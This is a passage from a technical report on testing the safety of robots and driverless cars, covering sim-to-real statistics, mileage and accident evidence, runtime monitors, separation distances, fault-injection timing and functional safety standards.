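| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

For the first policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90 percent confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulations eventually stop helping, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the paired trials. In the last test, π0 did well from all three positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained.

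To achieve this saving, Badithela and colleagues also adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible, and averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions. The guarantee requires the real and simulated objects to come from the same population, but the extra simulated objects came from a separate collection that the team had filtered for similarity. The stated confidence therefore depends on how well those extra objects match the real ones.

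Driving studies have reported much larger reductions in the number of real samples needed. In *Sim2Val* (2025), a simulator reconstructed recorded drives, so each real scene had a close simulated counterpart. Combining 138 real samples with simulation gave as narrow a confidence interval for the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections as 807 real samples alone. The method adjusts the real average according to how closely the real and simulated scores correlate. The correlation for this measure was 0.995, far higher than for the robot arm. Badithela and colleagues object that such intervals can be too narrow when there are few real samples. In their tests of the method, the intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulations.

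Both methods estimate averages, which limits their use for rare harm. A confidence interval 16 percentage points wide is useful for comparing how well two robots place toy food on a plate, but it can't distinguish a robot that injures someone once in 1,000 tasks from one that does so once in 100,000. If none of the 60 paired trials includes an injury, the trials also provide almost no information about how accurately the simulator predicts injuries.

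Newer work aims for tighter bounds from the same small number of real trials. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) combines simulators with a statistical method in which the tester bets against each possible value of the average and rules out a value when the bets against it win enough. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, extend the method so that the bound stays valid after every new trial. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the bound is tight enough, which saves time on a real robot. With an ordinary confidence interval, a tester who keeps checking and stops as soon as the result looks good will be wrong more often than the stated confidence allows.

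## Evidence from real trials, road miles and accidents

Real trials don't depend on a simulator's physics, but testers can run far fewer of them, and many sets of real trials contain no serious failure. A set without one still puts an upper limit on how often serious failures occur. The usefulness of that limit depends on the number of trials and how closely they resemble future use.

### What a clean record can show

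Suppose a robot has an unknown probability $p$ of a dangerous failure in each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

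By what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who has run 300 trials without a failure can say with 95 percent confidence that the robot fails in at most 1 percent of trials. That is a weak guarantee for a machine that could injure someone. A robot that hurt a person once in 200 tasks on average would still have a 22 percent chance of completing all 300 trials without hurting anyone, and one that did so once in 1,000 tasks would have a 74 percent chance.

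For machines that run continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. To show that a machine has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a developer needs 3 million hours without one, or 125 days of continuous work by 1,000 robots. Each failure during the test makes it longer.

| Dangerous failures observed | Hours needed to support the claim | Time with 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
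| 0 | 3.0 million | 125 days |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 198 days |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 262 days |

A robot that only just meets the failure rate its developer wants to claim would have a 5 percent chance of completing the 3 million hours without a failure. For a 90 percent chance, its true failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower than that.

The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but a software update can change that rate. If the developer updates the policy every 30 days, 1,000 robots give each version only 720,000 hours. A month without failures then supports an upper bound of about 4 failures per million hours. To add the months together, the developer needs evidence that the updates were too small to matter, such as a side-by-side test of the old and new versions.

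Changing conditions cause a similar problem. Suppose children were nearby in only 1 percent of the 3 million hours. The record then includes 30,000 hours around children, which supports a bound of one failure per 10,000 hours, 100 times weaker than the overall bound. If the robots later move from warehouses into kindergartens, the weaker bound applies. Repeating the same task also adds little evidence, because a robot that lifts the same pan from the same table 300 times has completed far fewer than 300 independent trials.

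### The mileage argument

Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the US research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, when the cars were still experimental. They started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its own rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

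Showing an improvement over human drivers takes much longer. To have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating a death rate 20 percent below the human one, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also warned that the human rate changes over time, having fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

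They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and would also need simulation and other methods. Their arithmetic still holds, but fleets now drive far more miles. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

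### Waymo's injury crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo publishes its crash rate per million miles beside an estimate of how often human drivers would crash over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

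Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 1,020. The count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo's advantage was greatest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It was smaller in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

The human figures come from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles on the same types of road. Waymo also adjusts them for where its cars drive. Suppose people crash 8 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each. Their average is 5. If Waymo drives 80 percent of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the adjusted benchmark is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2, or 6.8. Without this adjustment, Waymo's cars would look worse simply because they drive a larger share of their miles on the more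 dangerous streets.

People crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars. That makes it a reasonable comparison for judging the effect on present-day traffic, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent models and 92 percent fewer than drivers overall.

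Another dispute is over unreported crashes. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo raises the human drivers' injury crash rate to compensate. It acknowledges that the true share may vary by city. Without the correction, Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to about 74 percent, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. The airbag comparison is probably the best check, because Waymo makes no such correction there and still finds an 82 percent reduction. Airbags also open whether or not anyone is in the taxi, so empty cars can't explain that result.

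Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if someone alleges that the car contributed, because police data also omit vehicles that made no contact. This keeps the comparison consistent, but if a Waymo car stopped suddenly and caused two others to collide, the crash would not be counted.

Independent researchers have found a smaller advantage using a broader measure. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. The study found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, based on about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, however, Waymo had the higher rate. Waymo's newer figures show 84 percent fewer injury crashes there. Both results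 could be right, since they cover different years and kinds of crash.

All these averages also combine many versions of the software. Waymo says it does this because splitting the miles by version would make the statistics less reliable, which is true. But the 82 percent figure therefore describes the fleet's past performance, and a new release could be better or worse. Waymo relies on separate tests to check each new version before release.

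### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, but it has not passed Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires a record with no deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too small. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths over the same distance. If a fleet had one death in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. The national rate is also a poor match for city streets because it includes freeways, rural roads and motorcycles.

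The best available evidence is the combined figure for serious injuries and deaths, which corresponds to about 3 crashes when 58 were expected. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo identifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so the count may be slightly low. A large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but the combined figure doesn't measure deaths separately.

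Waymo has also reconstructed, in simulation, fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of fatal crash that happen now, but this method can't reveal new kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

More driving could settle the question fairly soon if the reduction is large. Suppose Waymo's true death rate is 80 percent below the 2013 national rate. After 580 million miles, Waymo would have an 87 percent chance of showing with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower. Quartz (2026) put its total at over 220 million miles through March, so it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace it would reach 580 million around the start of 2028, though its software would be different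 by then.

### Failures that a good average did not exclude

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). A separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

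The DMV called the entries into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". It had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents on 18 May, but the problem recurred despite Waymo's corrective steps. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept driving on city streets. The DMV said its restrictions would remain until Waymo showed that it had taken effective corrective action.

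Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so the 82 percent figure could not have ruled out the freeway problem. Adding freeway miles might not have revealed it either, because a crash rate doesn't count a car that drives past workers without hitting anyone.

An average can hide a rare hazard even when that hazard causes injuries. Suppose one kind of roadworks makes up 1 in 100,000 of Waymo's miles, and its cars are 100 times as likely to injure someone there as an average human driver is on an average mile. Over 271.3 million miles, that would add about one injury crash to the existing 180. The overall reduction would still round to 82 percent, but anyone working at those sites would face serious danger.

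Cars in a fleet also share software, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If three cars enter the same road closure, the three records may reflect a single error. The rule of three and the usual confidence intervals treat such events as independent. A fleet's results are therefore less certain than its mileage suggests, especially just after an update that reaches every car.

Some harm involves no collision. The Verge Today (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such delays rarely appear in the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government. To catch these problems early, regulators need records of near misses, blocked emergency vehicles and entries into closed roads, along with the miles driven in comparable situations.

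### What robot accident records show

Records of accidents with robots mostly come from factories. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (Zuo et al., 2025) sorted 303 accident reports into seven types. Unexpected activation accounted for over 60 percent of the accidents. Sensor and signal errors were more common in the later reports.

*Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents* (Guo, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, shows how an unexpected activation can injure someone. It studied 262 reports. The most frequent combination of errors began when a worker entered the robot's enclosure without first cutting its power and locking the switch. The robot didn't stop because it had no way to detect the worker. Often the worker had also misjudged whether the robot was active.

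These cases show that testers should check what happens when a person approaches a robot that is paused, under repair or about to restart, which a benchmark of completed tasks would leave out. They provide little evidence about how often a learned policy makes a bad decision. The 60 percent is also a share of reported accidents, not the probability that a robot will start unexpectedly. Of the 262 reports, 200 came from a previous study, 54 from a US government database and 8 from a Google search, so they are not a representative sample.

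Other records show different patterns because they include different injuries. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly amputated fingers or fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly fractured legs and feet. This difference can help testers choose which parts of a test dummy need force sensors.

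Insurance claims include many milder injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, or about 54 a year. In 85 percent of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed at most a week of work. Six cases of permanent total disability made up about half the cost, which shows how a few severe outcomes can account for much of the total harm.

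Many of these injuries didn't involve a robot moving on its own. The robot was switched off in at least 19 percent of the claims, and about a fifth came from overexertion and similar strain, for example from lifting robot parts. Counting every "robot-related" injury as a failure of the robot's control system would overstate how often such systems hurt people.

Annual claims fell by 51 percent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts. The risk per robot fell by more than 51 percent if robots became more common over the period, but the risk per hour spent beside a robot may not have fallen if companies moved people away from them.

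Robots can also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work, but accident reports don't capture this benefit. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* describes an analysis of European data in which greater use of robots reduced workplace injuries and deaths, but only in some economies. The finding covers all workplace injuries, so it doesn't show that the robots themselves were harmless.

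### Why humanoids and home robots lack comparable data

Exposure data measure how much opportunity a machine had to cause harm. For cars, miles driven are a good measure, police records provide a benchmark for human drivers, and US rules require companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Humanoids and home robots have no agreed equivalent of a mile. If exposure were measured in operating hours, an hour of folding laundry in an empty room would count as 60 times more exposure than a minute of carrying boiling water past a child, even though the minute carries more risk.

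The human benchmark is missing too. Police don't usually file a report when someone drops a pan at home, so there is no good estimate of how often that happens per hour of cooking. Workers' compensation records don't cover residents or visitors injured by a robot. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, found it hard to get statistics even for industrial robots. They knew about one accident, in which a mall security robot bruised a child's leg, only because the national press had covered it.

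A broader reporting system can record malfunctions as well as injuries and deaths, as the one for surgical robots does. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015) examined roughly 10,600 reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration over 14 years. In 1,557 reports, pieces of an instrument had broken off and fallen into the patient. Reporters classed 1,396 of these as malfunctions, 119 as injuries and one as a death. Counting only injuries would have missed most of these warnings. Surgeons control these robots, so the rates wouldn't apply to humanoids, but a similar record of malfunctions would work for humanoids too.

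Without such records, a clean history can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 home robots each work two hours a day for a year, and their maker hears of no injuries. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4 injuries per million hours if owners report every one. If they report only one in ten, the bound rises to 41. If someone is also in the room only a quarter of the time, the bound rises to about 160 per million hours near people. The maker could measure that time with the robot's sensors, and could also log the task, the software version and any near misses. Suresh and colleagues recommend that injury reports include the robot's model number, which would let investigators link an injury to the type of machine that caused it.

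## Testing whether the system stops safely

Road miles and accident reports take years to collect, and every update to a learned policy makes them less relevant. Developers therefore add safeguards that should prevent harm even when the policy is wrong. Often, a simple monitor checks the machine's state and switches from the policy to a fallback controller when the machine gets close to danger. The policy may have billions of parameters, but the monitor can be a few rules about distance, speed and force that an engineer can read and test one by one. *Physical AI* cites SOTER, a 2019 design that pairs an advanced controller with a safety-oriented one and switches between them under specified conditions.

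SOTER's guarantees hold only if its safety rules and its assumptions about the controllers are correct. The monitor also needs a separate source of information from the policy, because glare on a shared camera can blind both, as in the earlier fault tree. *Physical AI* recommends checks that don't depend on the policy's view of the scene, such as force or touch measurements, separate geometric calculations, or a second estimate of the robot's position.

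### From detection to a safe state

A protective response has four stages, and each can fail while the others work.

| Stage | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The monitor registers a person, a fault or a broken limit | Missed alarms, false alarms, time to detect |
| Decision | The monitor selects a response, such as slowing down or stopping | Wrong choices, time to decide |
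| Switch | The fallback takes over the actuators | Delay, and any policy commands that still get through |
| Safe state | The machine slows down and settles | Stopping time and distance, remaining risk |

Even a low false alarm rate can make a robot useless. A monitor that checks the scene ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 sets off a false alarm, the robot stops needlessly an average of 3.6 times an hour. Sooner or later, someone will loosen the threshold or switch the monitor off.

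Missed alarms matter most when the policy fails, so testers should measure the miss rate on recorded policy failures as well as on ordinary scenes.

The monitor also has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. If a car needs 11 metres to stop, an alarm 5 metres from a pedestrian comes too late, even if it is accurate. A threshold that triggers earlier leaves more room to stop but interrupts the policy more often.

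To find out which stage failed, testers need to record the action the policy proposed, the command the system let through, and what the machine then did. *Physical AI* makes the same distinction. If the monitor blocked a dangerous command and the arm kept moving anyway, a better detector wouldn't have helped.

### Control barrier functions

Some safeguards correct the policy's commands continuously instead of waiting to take over. Many of them use a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which is positive when the machine's state $x$ is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The safeguard accepts a command $u$ only if

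$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the machine may use it up.

Suppose the margin $h$ is the distance to a stationary person minus 0.5 metres, and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. At 1.5 metres from the person, $h$ is 1 metre, so the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 0.6 metres it may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres it may not approach at all. If the policy commands a higher speed, the safeguard usually substitutes the closest command that satisfies the rule.

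The mathematics guarantees safety only if the robot's measurement of its state is accurate, its actuators respond as the model predicts, and at least one permitted command exists. A failing sensor breaks the first assumption. If the distance reading freezes at 1.5 metres, the safeguard keeps permitting a speed of 2 metres per second, and the robot reaches the person in 0.75 seconds. The rule appears satisfied throughout because the safeguard calculates the margin from the frozen reading.

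A failing actuator breaks the second assumption. To follow the speed limit in this example, the robot has to brake at up to 4 m/s². With worn brakes that manage only 1 m/s², it would hit the person at 1 m/s, even with correct measurements and commands. Someone walking quickly towards a robot in a corner can break the third assumption, because no available command would preserve the margin. Testers should therefore inject faults with the safeguard switched on and measure the real distance with an instrument outside the robot.

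### How far away a person has to be

For a robot that must stop before touching anyone, the delays at each stage add up to a distance. The protective separation distance is the smallest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the formula from ISO/TS 15066, which with constant speeds becomes

$$S_p = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

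The person approaches at speed $v_h$ and the robot at speed $v_r$. $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. The margin $C$ covers how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and the margins $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

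A person might walk at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves at 1.0 metre per second, stops in 0.3 seconds and needs 0.15 metres to brake.

| Contribution | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the robot has stopped | 0.64 m | 1.28 m |
| Robot's movement before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| Braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total before margins | 0.89 m | 1.93 m |

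Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the required distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the formula to find the highest speed allowed at a given distance. At 0.89 metres, the robot may move at 1.0 metre per second if it reacts in 0.1 seconds, but at only about 0.09 metres per second if it needs 0.5 seconds.

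Reaction time includes everything before the brakes act. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) counts the time to collect the data, process it on a nearby computer or in the cloud, and activate the stop. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that functional safety standards require designers to use the worst-case execution time, rather than a typical one, and to allow for hardware faults. If a neural network usually finds a person in 50 milliseconds but sometimes takes 400, the designer has to use 400.

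The other inputs also need checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of only 0.236 metres, before adding the margins for detecting the person, for an arm that moves at up to 5 metres per second and reacts in 4 milliseconds. The calculation assumes that the arm takes 100 milliseconds to stop but travels only 5 centimetres in that time. Steady braking from 5 metres per second would take 25 centimetres, which raises the total to about 0.44 metres. The standard figure for a person's approach speed, 1.6 metres per second, is a walking speed. For a child running at 3 metres per second, the distance in the first example would rise from 0.89 to 1.45 metres.

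Better sensing can let a robot work closer to people. Many factories surround a robot with a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when someone breaks one. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes monitors that instead track the person continuously and calculate everywhere the person and the robot could reach. These monitors let a robot keep working when someone is about 0.2 metres away, as long as the tracking doesn't fail.

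The formula is harder to apply to walking robots. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride, and the robot may be walking towards the light curtain when someone crosses it. The study therefore uses the longest stopping time it measured and restricts the robot's route and speed. It presents the result as a worst-case estimate rather than a certified distance, which is appropriate because the longest time in a set of trials may not be the longest possible.

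### Vision-language models as safety monitors

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, might be a good monitor because it can recognise hazards that nobody wrote a rule for. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested whether such models can judge collisions. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, contains 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot and a person share a home. The models saw images from three moments. They had to decide whether the robot was safe, touching its surroundings or touching the person and, in a separate task, warn of a collision that was about to happen.

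Each task had 450 clips, divided equally among the three answers. The score, macro-F1, accounts for both missed cases and false positives for each answer, then averages the three results. Random guessing would score about 33 percent. The table shows the results with colour images from all four cameras.

| | Current state (macro-F1) | Early warning (macro-F1) | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
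| GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 47.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2% | 48.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 46.3% | 40.8% | 34.0% |
| Human expert | 74.1% | 75.3% | 22.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored 56.2 percent, the best result on either task. Gemini 3.1 Pro with colour-coded depth images had the best early-warning score, at 51.2 percent. A robot that used GPT-5.5 as its monitor would have stopped unnecessarily in about three quarters of near misses, in which the robot and the person came within 1.5 metres of each other but did not collide.

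The models were worst at detecting collisions with furniture and walls. Averaged over all models and types of image, they detected 21.5 percent of the robot's collisions with its surroundings and 39 percent of those with a person. In some cases a wall filled the view of the arm's camera, but the model reported no contact because the image did not show the robot pushing into the wall. The human expert also found these collisions the hardest to judge, so the cameras may not show enough to identify them.

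The warning scores slightly understate what a monitor could do. When models got an imminent collision with the surroundings wrong, about half the time they attributed the danger to the person instead, and a monitor that stops the robot for any alarm would still have stopped it. Fewer false alarms didn't necessarily mean better judgment. When Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 was given only an overhead map of movements, its false alarms fell to 6 percent, but it also missed most of the imminent collisions with furniture and walls.

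A small check on real recordings gave similar results. GPT-5.5 correctly judged whether a mobile robot was dangerously close to someone in 52 percent of cases, which is close to chance, and raised a false alarm in 10 of 12 near misses. Newer models may do better. In Google's tests, Gemini Robotics ER 2 detected nearby people far more reliably than ER 1.6, but a monitor also has to judge whether part of the robot, such as its elbow, is going to hit them.

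Speed may be a bigger obstacle than accuracy. TouchSafeBench's clips of imminent collisions with a person ended between 0.17 and 0.67 seconds before contact. The robot in the earlier example needs 0.3 seconds to stop, which leaves at most 0.37 seconds for the cameras, the model and the stop signal together. A model that took a second to answer would add 2.6 metres to the separation distance. TouchSafeBench scores the model's answers but doesn't test whether the model could stop a robot in time.

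For now, these models should not be the only thing that triggers a stop. A developer could use one for slower decisions, such as forbidding hot loads while a toddler is in the room, and leave emergency stops to a laser scanner with a simple distance rule. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar split, in which a geometric system detects collisions and a language model explains and checks that system's evidence. They left a comparison with purely geometric monitors to later work, so the benchmark doesn't show how much better those would be.

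### When cutting the power makes things worse

Once the monitor has raised an alarm, the machine needs to reach a safe state. An engineer can make many factory machines safe by cutting the power. But cutting the power can cause an accident if the machine needs power to stay up or stops in a dangerous place.

| Machine | What happens without power | Safer response | What that response needs |
|---|---|---|---|
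| Balancing humanoid | It falls | Kneel or sit, then cut the power | Working leg motors and a sense of balance |
| Arm holding a heavy load | The arm sags or drops the load | Lock the joints and keep the gripper closed | Brakes and a gripper that hold without power |
| Drone 10 metres up | It hits the ground at about 14 metres per second | Descend under control | Enough working rotors and clear ground |
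| Car on a freeway | It rolls to a stop in a live lane | Pull over | Steering, brakes and a view of the next lane |

Fallbacks tend to fail in the last column, because the fault that set off the alarm may also have disabled the part the fallback needs. A car that has lost its cameras may not be able to change lanes safely, so stopping in its lane with its hazard lights on could be the least bad option.

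Agility Robotics makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, an early safeguard, a safety controller outside the robot, created a new hazard because Digit fell whenever it lost communication with the controller. Agility then put a safety controller on the robot itself, separate from the main control system, and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes this as keeping the actuators powered while the machine slows down, and removing power only afterwards. Even so, Agility kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

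In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. It watches for people and responds by moving out of the way, stopping or sitting down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner. Kneeling makes sense as a safe state because a kneeling robot has less far to fall and balances more easily.

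However, one successful descent on video is weak evidence of safety. A tester would want to know how often the robot fails to detect someone, and how long it takes to kneel from the worst point in its stride. The descent could also trap the foot of someone standing close by. Digit 5 can carry about 50 pounds (23 kilograms), so the tests should include kneeling with a full load. They should also include kneeling with a weakened leg motor.

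Agility's operating record isn't yet enough to answer these questions. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but earlier Digit robots had to work behind barriers, so those hours include little time close to people. According to the article, humanoids with legs are also less predictable around people than similar robots on wheels.

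Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a handheld stop control from FORT Robotics and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027. Given what happened with the earlier external controller, an obvious test is to cut the link to these systems while the robot is mid-step.

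### Timing the whole response

A detector, a brake and a fallback controller can each pass their own tests and still be too slow together. *Physical AI* recommends testing the complete machine by injecting faults during representative tasks. The faults include badly exposed images, delayed commands, lost messages, overheating, restricted actuators and loss of power. Testers measure how long the system takes to detect the fault and intervene, and check whether it isolates the failing part and reaches a state with acceptable remaining risk.

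A test could use the robot from the separation example, which moves at 1.0 metre per second. Its designers allowed for a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The testers freeze the camera that detects people, and at the same moment a dummy on a rail starts towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The times below are invented.

| Time after the fault | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The camera freezes and the dummy starts to move |
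| 0.20 s | The monitor detects that the image is out of date |
| 0.25 s | The monitor orders a stop |
| 0.30 s | The brakes begin to act |
| 0.60 s | The robot is standing still |

The robot stopped correctly, but it took 0.3 seconds to react instead of 0.1. By the separation formula, the dummy had to start at least 1.41 metres away to avoid contact. If the designers had allowed only 0.89 metres, the robot would have hit the dummy, even though it might have passed the same test with a working camera.

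The test has to start with the fault, which Boeing's simulator test of MCAS did not do. Timing only the braking would cover the last 0.3 seconds and miss the slow detection before it. If a robot needs a supervisor to react, the total should include the supervisor's reaction time. *Physical AI* advises that emergency protection should act without waiting for a user's decision.

Some faults can disable the policy and its monitor together. An overheated processor slows itself down, which delays every program running on it, and a drop in voltage can shut down several parts at once. Testers should therefore overheat the real computer and interrupt the real power supply, because simulating a fault in one program would leave the monitor working when the real fault could disable it too. A humanoid would need a harness or padding for these tests, and testers should repeat the power cut at different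 points in its stride.

As with harm scores, an average response time can hide the one slow stop that hurts someone. Testers should set a time limit in advance and count how often the system's response to a given fault exceeds it. If no trial exceeds the limit, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often responses to that fault are too slow.

The test should continue after the robot stops. If the camera image returns for a moment, a badly designed system might resume at full speed and then lose the image again. *Physical AI* says that a robot should return to normal operation only when there is evidence that the cause of the stop is gone. Testers can check this by making the fault come and go, and by watching what happens to anyone who stepped closer to the robot while it was stopped.

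The results apply only to the exact machine tested. *Physical AI* recommends recording the hardware and software versions, the operating limits, and anything left untested. A heavier load, a worn brake or a new policy can change the stopping time. Developers therefore need to repeat the affected tests after such changes, including updates meant only to make the robot better at its task.

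## Technical standards and safety cases

After timing a robot's emergency stop, a developer still has to decide how reliable the stop must be and convince others that it meets that requirement. Technical standards offer agreed methods for this, but no single standard covers a robot with a learned policy. Different committees have written separate standards for broken parts, systems that misjudge their surroundings, AI, and particular kinds of robot. Developers therefore have to combine several standards and explain how their evidence fits together, usually in a document called a safety case.

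### When a part fails

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with how reliably protective functions work. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, and ISO 13849 adapts the approach to machinery. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, uses IEC 61508's definition of a safety function, which is a function intended to achieve or maintain a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event. Stopping a robot arm before it reaches a person is an example. Engineers rate each safety function separately, so one robot can have a very reliable emergency stop and a less reliable speed limit.

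ISO 13849 calls the rating a performance level (PL), and IEC 61508 calls it a safety integrity level (SIL). For functions in frequent or constant use, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | PL a | None |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 333,000 hours | PL b | SIL 1 |
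| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 to 1 million hours | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours | PL e | SIL 3 |

ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, typically requires performance level d (PL d) for the functions that guard against the highest risks, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of an IEEE study group. PL d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate this rate from failure data for the scanners, relays and brakes, rather than running robots for the millions of hours needed to demonstrate it.

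They can improve the rate by adding a second channel that does the same job, or by adding checks that stop the machine when they detect a fault. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the checks detect. If $\lambda$ is a channel's rate of dangerous failures, $c$ the diagnostic coverage, $T$ the time between full inspections and $\beta$ the share of failures that disable both channels together, the rate for two channels is roughly

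$$\big[(1-c)\lambda\big]^2\,T + \beta\,(1-c)\lambda$$

Suppose one channel fails dangerously 5 times in a million hours, engineers inspect it once a year, and 2 percent of failures affect both channels.

| Arrangement | Dangerous failures per hour | Range |
|---|---|---|
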